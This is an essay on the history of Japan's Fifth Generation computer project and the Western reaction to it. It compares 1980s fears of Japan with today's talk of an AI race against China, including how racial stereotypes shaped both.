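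The argument from principle does not explain what happened in Japan, where ICOT got an operating system running in KL1. Warren compared that feat to climbing Everest, which is high praise but gives companies little reason to write their software in KL1. Hewitt was also not a neutral judge, because he had invented the message-passing method he preferred. His commercial point is stronger, and Warren made it too, even though he believed in logic programming. Single processors were getting faster so quickly, and the connections between processors were so slow, that parallel machines struggled to compete. The Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

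A more flexible project might have changed course around 1986. ICOT had fixed its phases, milestones and hardware in advance, and Warren thought this kept it from reconsidering. The New York Times took a similar view in a story of 5 June 1992, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. In its account, the project's direction had seemed wise in 1982, but the computer industry had since gone another way, and Japan's celebrated patience had become a liability. MITI said that week that it would give the software away to anyone who wanted it.

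### Expert systems in Japanese companies

Companies could run knowledge-based systems on ordinary computers, so the systems could have mattered even though ICOT failed to sell its machines. The best comparison of how Japan and the United States used knowledge-based systems comes from a panel that Feigenbaum chaired. The panel's report, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994), drew on visits to 19 Japanese sites in March 1992. DARPA and another American government agency paid for the study.

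Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S* summarises the panel's findings:

| Activity | Finding |
|---|---|
| Basic research | United States ahead in quality and quantity |
| Applied research and development | Similar quantity, Japan ahead in quality |
| Systems in use, relative to the size of each economy | Equal, but growing faster in Japan |
| Integration with other software, and use in consumer products | Japan ahead |

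Sekisui Heim, a maker of prefabricated houses, was Feigenbaum's favourite example. It had bought most of a small AI company, invested about $3.5 million in expert systems for its factories and estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Japanese companies also had better help from computer makers. Hitachi and Fujitsu sold and supported expert-system software, while the large American makers did little of either. Both firms had lent researchers to ICOT, but they evidently saw a market for expert systems and not for ICOT's computers.

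Feigenbaum described the American position as "good but getting worse", close to what he had said in 1983. His findings support part of that warning, because Japanese companies took up his technology quickly and used it well. But the findings do not support the forecast that knowledge-based systems would dominate computing. Thousands were in routine use worldwide by 1994, compared with well over 100 million personal computers. Stevens also thought the world would "PROBABLY" not adopt knowledge-based systems as a major alternative to the mainstream ways of writing software.

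The claim about industrial dominance was even less accurate. Japan's economy stagnated for most of the 1990s while the American one boomed, but Japan should have pulled further ahead if skill with expert systems decided which country led in industry. This is weak evidence on its own, since the collapse of Japanese share and property prices would have hidden any modest benefit from better software. Judging by Sekisui Heim's figures, the benefit was modest. Saving $8 million a year is an excellent return on $3.5 million, but it only made one builder more efficient.

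Another, more general reason to doubt the claim is that a very useful technology can have little strategic importance if its benefits spread easily abroad. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) proposes that a technology's strategic importance to a nation is the product of three quantities: its usefulness, the size of the effects that private companies and individual military organisations fail to take into account, and the extent to which those effects stay within one country. Expert systems were very useful, but their benefits spread easily. Researchers published the methods, companies in both countries used them, and Japan eventually gave ICOT's software away.

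### Chips and supercomputers

The worry about memory chips was better founded. Japanese companies already dominated the market for 64K chips when Feigenbaum and McCorduck were writing. Intel, which had pioneered this kind of memory, stopped making it in 1985. By the late 1980s Japanese firms made roughly three quarters of the world's memory chips, and in 1988 they sold about half of all semiconductors. Hewitt credits an earlier MITI project on chip-making with helping them reach this position; ICOT played no part. Ding and Dafoe list chips among the assets that have been strategic since 1980, because few suppliers make them, buyers have few substitutes and a hostile country could cut off the supply.

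Japan's supercomputers were just as real a challenge. In 1992 a four-processor machine from NEC was the fastest in the world on a standard test of scientific arithmetic, at about 20 billion operations a second, although a sixteen-processor machine from the American company Cray could do more work overall. A Fujitsu computer ranked first in the world in November 1993, and Japanese machines headed six of the seven half-yearly lists from then until the end of 1996. These computers did arithmetic, not the logical inference that ICOT was working on, and NEC and Fujitsu were a better guide to Japan's strength in computing than ICOT was.

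Japan did not keep its lead in chips or supercomputers for long. By 1993 American companies were again selling more chips than Japanese companies, largely because of Intel's processors for personal computers, and South Korea's Samsung had become the largest maker of memory. In June 1997 an American machine built from thousands of ordinary Intel processors took first place in the supercomputer ranking. General-purpose chips had caught up with specialised machines in supercomputing too. Japan remained a major producer of both chips and supercomputers, so people had been right to call it a serious rival, but those who expected it to take over were extrapolating from its best years.

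### Whether the project was ever meant to produce goods

ICOT's defenders reply that the lack of products proves nothing, because the project was basic research. Furukawa wrote that its planners had discussed shifting Japan from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to world science, with all the risks of original work. He wrote this after the commercial hopes had failed, but Shapiro had described the same aim in 1982. Bibel put the project's economic impact in 1992 at "probably close to zero", but he thought this was the wrong test for such research and expected the impact to become enormous in the long run. Parallel processors did become standard in later decades, but with general-purpose chips and without KL1.

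But besides advancing science, the planners had wanted "bargaining power" abroad and higher productivity at home. They had organised the work around prototype machines, with engineers on loan from the companies that might later build them. Warren thought this framework suited industrial development better than research. Stevens admitted that outsiders never knew whether the project was research or industrial development, and he was unsure whether Japan had wanted product prototypes at all.

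These aims are compatible. A country whose laboratories make original discoveries has something to offer in negotiations for other people's technology, even if it never sells a machine based on those discoveries. The reply therefore answers the charge that the project failed outright, and Stevens thought the project had "ABSOLUTELY" given Japan a new standing in computer science. But the reply also weakens the case for alarm in 1983, because basic research that Japan intended to publish was never likely to shut other countries out of an industry. Western observers had some excuse for missing this, since the planners had promised so much else. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, complained in 1992 that critics who had once called the project reckless now blamed it for missing its grand goals.

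### Whether the Western programmes averted the danger

The Western programmes cannot take credit for the forecast's failure. A warning can look foolish afterwards because people acted on it, but MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey and ESPRIT did not produce a reasoning computer either. Warren judged ICOT's research to be on a par with MCC's, and DARPA never produced its general-purpose expert system. ICOT's machines had no market to lose to Western competitors. Japanese companies turned them down, including several that had helped to staff the project.

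DARPA has a better claim to some of the credit for the ordinary processors that overtook ICOT's hardware. It funded university research on fast, simple processors from about 1980, and its chip-making service helped researchers test their designs. But that research began before Japan announced its plan, and manufacturers developed the results to sell workstations.

The danger was real in memory chips, where the main American responses were a 1986 trade agreement with Japan and Sematech, a consortium of chip makers that the Pentagon helped to fund from 1987. These measures may have helped American chip makers recover, though Ding and Dafoe conclude that American efforts to identify strategic technologies in this period repeatedly went wrong and missed their stated goals. Neither measure was among the four programmes that followed the Fifth Generation announcement, and the company that overtook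 the Japanese memory makers was Korean.

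## Race narratives, from Japan in the 1980s to China today

A race narrative is a story in which nations compete for a technology that only one of them can win. "Race" here means a contest, not ethnicity, though people who tell such stories often make claims about the rival nation's character too. Those claims need to be considered separately from the competition, because a country can be a real competitor even when claims about its people are false.

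### From a rival's plan to a bigger budget

Race narratives usually start by treating a rival's announced goals as certain to be achieved. MITI's planners hoped for computers that could hold conversations and draw inferences, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck predicted that "those machines are going to be intelligent." They then claimed that there would be only one winner, because knowledge technology would turn a small advantage into a large and eventually decisive one. That made delay look fatal. They wrote that information technology was doubling in power every two years and that Americans could decide only "when we shall participate, not if".

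The urgency depends on both of the earlier claims. If the plan is only a hope, other countries can wait and see whether it works. If many countries can use the technology, a country that starts late loses some sales but not the contest. Feigenbaum and McCorduck undercut the second claim themselves. Joseph Weizenbaum, in his review for The New York Review of Books, quoted their warning against letting the technology slip away to Japan, which had a "longstanding casual attitude toward secrecy" in such matters. That attitude might be a reason to keep military secrets from Japan, but a country that leaks its technology is poorly placed to hold a decisive advantage in it.

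The experts who raise the alarm are often the people a government would pay to respond. John McCarthy wrote in his review for Reason that Western computer scientists had used the Japanese project to spur on their governments. In his notes for the review, he also blamed journalists for their convention of holding readers' attention by threatening them with death. The experts may still be right, since anyone able to spot a real danger in computing probably works in the field, and some races are real, as American memory-chip makers found out. But a government should seek evidence for each claim from someone who will not get the money.

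### Garvey's argument about promises and threats

Colin Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that American AI researchers began invoking a threat because their promises no longer brought in funding. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecasts had helped bring in generous funding from DARPA, then called ARPA. When the predicted thinking machines failed to appear, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled, researchers felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. By the early 1970s the agency had lost patience, and by Moravec's account it cut some contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing.

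In Garvey's account, Feigenbaum saw that officials who would no longer fund AI for its promise might fund it to keep Japan from fulfilling that promise first. He gave an invited keynote at the Tokyo conference in 1981, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Back in the United States, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

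It is puzzling that the prospect of Japan building intelligent machines frightened the officials Garvey describes, since they had stopped believing that anyone could build them. The most likely explanation is that Japan's record restored AI's credibility. MITI, which was now backing AI, had already backed industries that went on to beat American ones.

Garvey's chronology is a bigger problem. Planning for MCC, Strategic Computing and ESPRIT began before the book appeared, but he says that the first two followed it "within months". He also says that Strategic Computing's budget inspired ESPRIT, but planning for ESPRIT began before planning for Strategic Computing.

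The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the Japanese threat helped people get funding for plans they already had. The best evidence comes from Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, who presented the Japanese to Congress as "the arch-enemies" while privately thinking they were well behind. Feigenbaum, by contrast, seems to have believed his warning. Garvey infers a fund-raising strategy from Feigenbaum's recollections, but Feigenbaum could have been sincere even if he benefited from the alarm.

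Garvey also complains that Americans called the Japanese project a failure without holding their own programmes to the same standard. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success: "We've got the money." The complaint is mostly fair. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman did compare Strategic Computing with its targets, but their history appeared in 2002, nearly twenty years after the programme began.

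### How the book described the Japanese

A race narrative needs only a rival government or industry, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck also offered a theory of the rival's people. Much of it was admiring, and they gave evidence for some of their praise. They called knowledge "a Japanese passion" and pointed out that Japanese newspapers sold about as many copies as American ones in a country with half the population. They also cited Japanese schoolchildren's performance in mathematics and science. Readers could check these claims, but good schools were weak evidence that forty engineers could build a reasoning machine in ten years.

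Elsewhere their admiration became stereotype, and they explained the project by the nature of the Japanese. They called the Japanese "a proud people" whose pride fired "the national will" to succeed. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was in their view a type "rare enough in the West but almost unheard of in the East", which praised him by disparaging other Asians. They did reject the cliché that the Japanese could only copy, which they said Fuchi despised and many Japanese believed. They also reported that some of ICOT's firms were reluctant, which contradicts the idea of a single national will.

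These passages contain very little hostility. Feigenbaum and McCorduck liked the people they met and wanted Americans to join them in the adventure. But a reader could still fit the book into a more hostile story. Schlossstein, who praised its portrait of Japanese "drivenness", began his review with the nineteenth-century slogan "Rich Country, Strong Army" and recounted Japan's conquest of Korea and Manchuria before discussing computers. That history makes a research laboratory look like a continuation of Japan's military expansion.

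Schlossstein was about to publish *Kensei*, a thriller about Japan's drive for supremacy in high technology. William Wetherall (1985) reviewed it along with three similar books in *'Japanese peril' revived in popular novels*. In *Paranoia invents rebirth of Yellow Peril*, a shorter version for a magazine, he wrote that *Kensei* "epitomizes the renascent 'yellow peril' syndrome". But he thought the magazine's headline exaggerated the paranoia in most of the novels.

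### The wider Japan panic

"Yellow Peril" is an old name for the fear that Asian peoples will overrun the West. Kaiser Wilhelm II used the phrase about China. In *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009), the historian M. J. Heale traces its revival in American politics between about 1980 and 1993. Shortly after Ronald Reagan left office in 1989, a poll found that Americans regarded Japan as a greater threat than the Soviet Union. Heale accepts that economic anxiety contributed, but puts more weight on Reagan's economic policies, partisan politics, a media war and the end of the Cold War. The end of the Cold War came too late to influence the four computing programmes, which had all been running for about five years by the time of the poll.

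*Japan-Bashing, an Ugly American Tradition*, a 1989 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, described how the stereotype of the Japanese had changed. Westerners had long said that the Japanese could not build good aircraft, and then that they could not build cars or computers. Once the Japanese had built all three, the same critics credited them with superhuman patience and a secret master plan. The article pointed out that British and Dutch investors were putting more money into the United States than the Japanese were, yet nobody was warning of a British plot. It still accepted that foreigners had legitimate reasons to worry about Japan's new financial power.

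Scholars now call this second stereotype techno-Orientalism. Kerry McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, traces the term to the literary scholar Edward Said, who used "Orientalism" for the Western habit of portraying the East as backward and passive. In 1995 David Morley and Kevin Robins added "techno" to describe Western unease, mixed with fascination, at a Japan that seemed more modern than the West. The two stereotypes seem opposite, but both explain the work of Japanese engineers by the supposed traits of Japanese people. Together they can't be disproved, because one or the other can explain any result.

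Hostility toward Japan was most open over cars. In June 1982, a Chrysler supervisor and his stepson, who had lost his job in the industry, fatally beat Vincent Chin in the Detroit area. A witness heard one of the men blame Chin for Americans being out of work. Chin was a Chinese American draftsman with no connection to Japanese cars. Peter Tasker recalls in the Nikkei Asian Review that House Speaker Tip O'Neill promised in Detroit to "fix the Japanese like they've never been fixed before". Congressman Jack Brooks said the United States should have dropped four atomic bombs on Japan instead of two.

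There is much less evidence about computing policy. William Norris of Control Data, who called the meeting that led to MCC, wanted to keep Japanese graduate students out of American universities, but he failed. Kahn, however, based his case on Japan's spending, and the British government based its case on foreign competition. Politicians' anger over cars may have made Congress more willing to pay for computers, though nobody has shown that it did.

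Some complaints about Japanese computer companies were also accurate. Tasker mentions an industrial espionage case involving Hitachi executives, and in 1983 the company pleaded guilty to a conspiracy over stolen IBM secrets. Prosecutors based the case on what certain employees had done, not on a view of Japanese character.

### McInerney on the talk about China

McInerney argues that American talk of an "AI arms race" with China revives these images by presenting the two countries as civilisations that can never be reconciled, and by applying the techno-Orientalist picture of Japan to China, where it joins an older fear of the Chinese. She calls the result "Yellow Techno-Peril".

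McInerney's clearest example is a 2019 article by the journalist Craig Smith, a correspondent for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He traced China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept controls "with a docility that surprises Western observers". An air force general, Richard Moore, suggested in 2023 that American military AI would be more ethical because the United States was a "Judeo-Christian society". Both men attributed a government's policy to the supposed nature of a civilisation. China's government can be criticised without such claims, and McInerney calls criticism of its abuses in Xinjiang important and necessary.

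She set up daily Google alerts in 2022 and 2023 for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition", skimmed the headlines for pertinent articles, mainly from American media, and read their language closely. This method can show that racialised language exists and how it works, but not how common it is. The alerts were also bound to favour articles about rivalry.

Close readings can also go too far. McInerney treats a remark that Sputnik awoke America's "animal spirits" as a biological image that risks echoing scientific racism. But "animal spirits" is a standard phrase in economics, where John Maynard Keynes used it for the confidence that makes people invest.

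Her stronger evidence comes from the American government's actions. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, began with economic espionage and spread to cases with almost any connection to China. MIT Technology Review found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. In 2021 three senators proposed to deny Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in science and technology. The bill failed, as did Norris's idea for Japanese students forty years earlier. A government may have good reason to guard particular research, but both proposals would have turned away every student of one nationality, regardless of their conduct.

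### Race language as an argument against regulation

In the 1980s, people who warned about Japan mostly wanted public money, and American companies also wanted protection from antitrust suits. AI companies now have enormous private investment, and the warning about China has become an argument against regulating them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Gilad Abiri, 2025) collects examples. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. Supporters of the ban said the United States would lose to China without it, but it did not become law.

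Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, doubts that dropping the rules would secure a lasting lead. According to Stanford's AI Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in the thirteen months to February 2025. These figures show how fast a lead can shrink, but not how large it is now. He also thinks good rules can help innovation, although he acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

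Supporters of a race can use the same figures to argue that, if China is only slightly behind, even a short delay would give it the lead. The disagreement is about whether a brief lead can become permanent. Feigenbaum and McCorduck asserted something like this in 1983 without saying much about how it would happen. The explanation offered today is that AI that is good at AI research could improve itself and pull further ahead with each improvement.

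Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take that possibility seriously and still oppose racing. They point out that the United States might lose, that a race could cause a war, and that the winner might be unable to control the AI it had built. American politicians have mostly drawn the opposite conclusion. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI able to match people at most mental work, and in September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

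### How far the comparison with Japan holds

Daum (2026), in *What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'*, reprints a 1988 warning by the columnist Jack Anderson with "Japan" changed to "China", and it reads as if it were written this year. The warning describes a nation of engineers facing a nation of lawyers and hints at a deliberate plan to take over the American economy, though Anderson admitted he had no proof of one.

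The exercise shows that the same language can be used about either country, which is a good reason to distrust it. But the exercise can't show that the fear is as groundless now as it was then, because a claim that was false about Japan could be true about China. Daum himself notes "huge differences" between the two countries.

The most important difference is military. Japan was an ally that had left its defence largely to the United States, as an article in Prospect points out, and Garvey has described the Fifth Generation project as open, international and free of military influence. China is a nuclear-armed rival with a policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. Even Americans who were content to buy Japanese computers could reasonably worry about a Chinese lead in military AI.

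China has also stated its ambitions, in a 2017 government plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Garvey, who considered the Japanese threat empty, cited the plan when he allowed that the Chinese threat "may have some substance". But he described its aim as "world domination in AI by 2030", so even a critic of race narratives made a rival's goal sound more threatening than it was. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on the goal that most alarms Washington, which is racing to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human.

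The evidence for China's capabilities goes beyond its announcements. ICOT had only a handful of computers and terminals when Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited, while Chinese companies already have models that people around the world use and anyone can test. The first claim in the race narrative therefore has much better support now than it had in 1983.

The claim that only one country can win has less support, because knowledge of how to build the models still spreads quickly. One route is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If so, part of China's progress depended on American progress, much as critics used to say that Japan's depended on imported science. It would also be hard for an American company to keep a lead while selling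 access to its best model.

Chips are harder to copy. In the 1980s, American computer makers depended on Japanese memory chips. Now Chinese AI companies want processors that American firms design and a Taiwanese company manufactures, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. The controls give the US government a way to slow China that it never had against ICOT. They also make Taiwan, which China claims, more valuable to both sides.

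The military rivalry with China therefore makes a justified fear more serious, but it also makes an exaggerated one more dangerous. Western governments that overestimated ICOT spent some money as a result, part of it on useful research. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race between two nuclear powers could tempt them to hand launch decisions to machines and could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.
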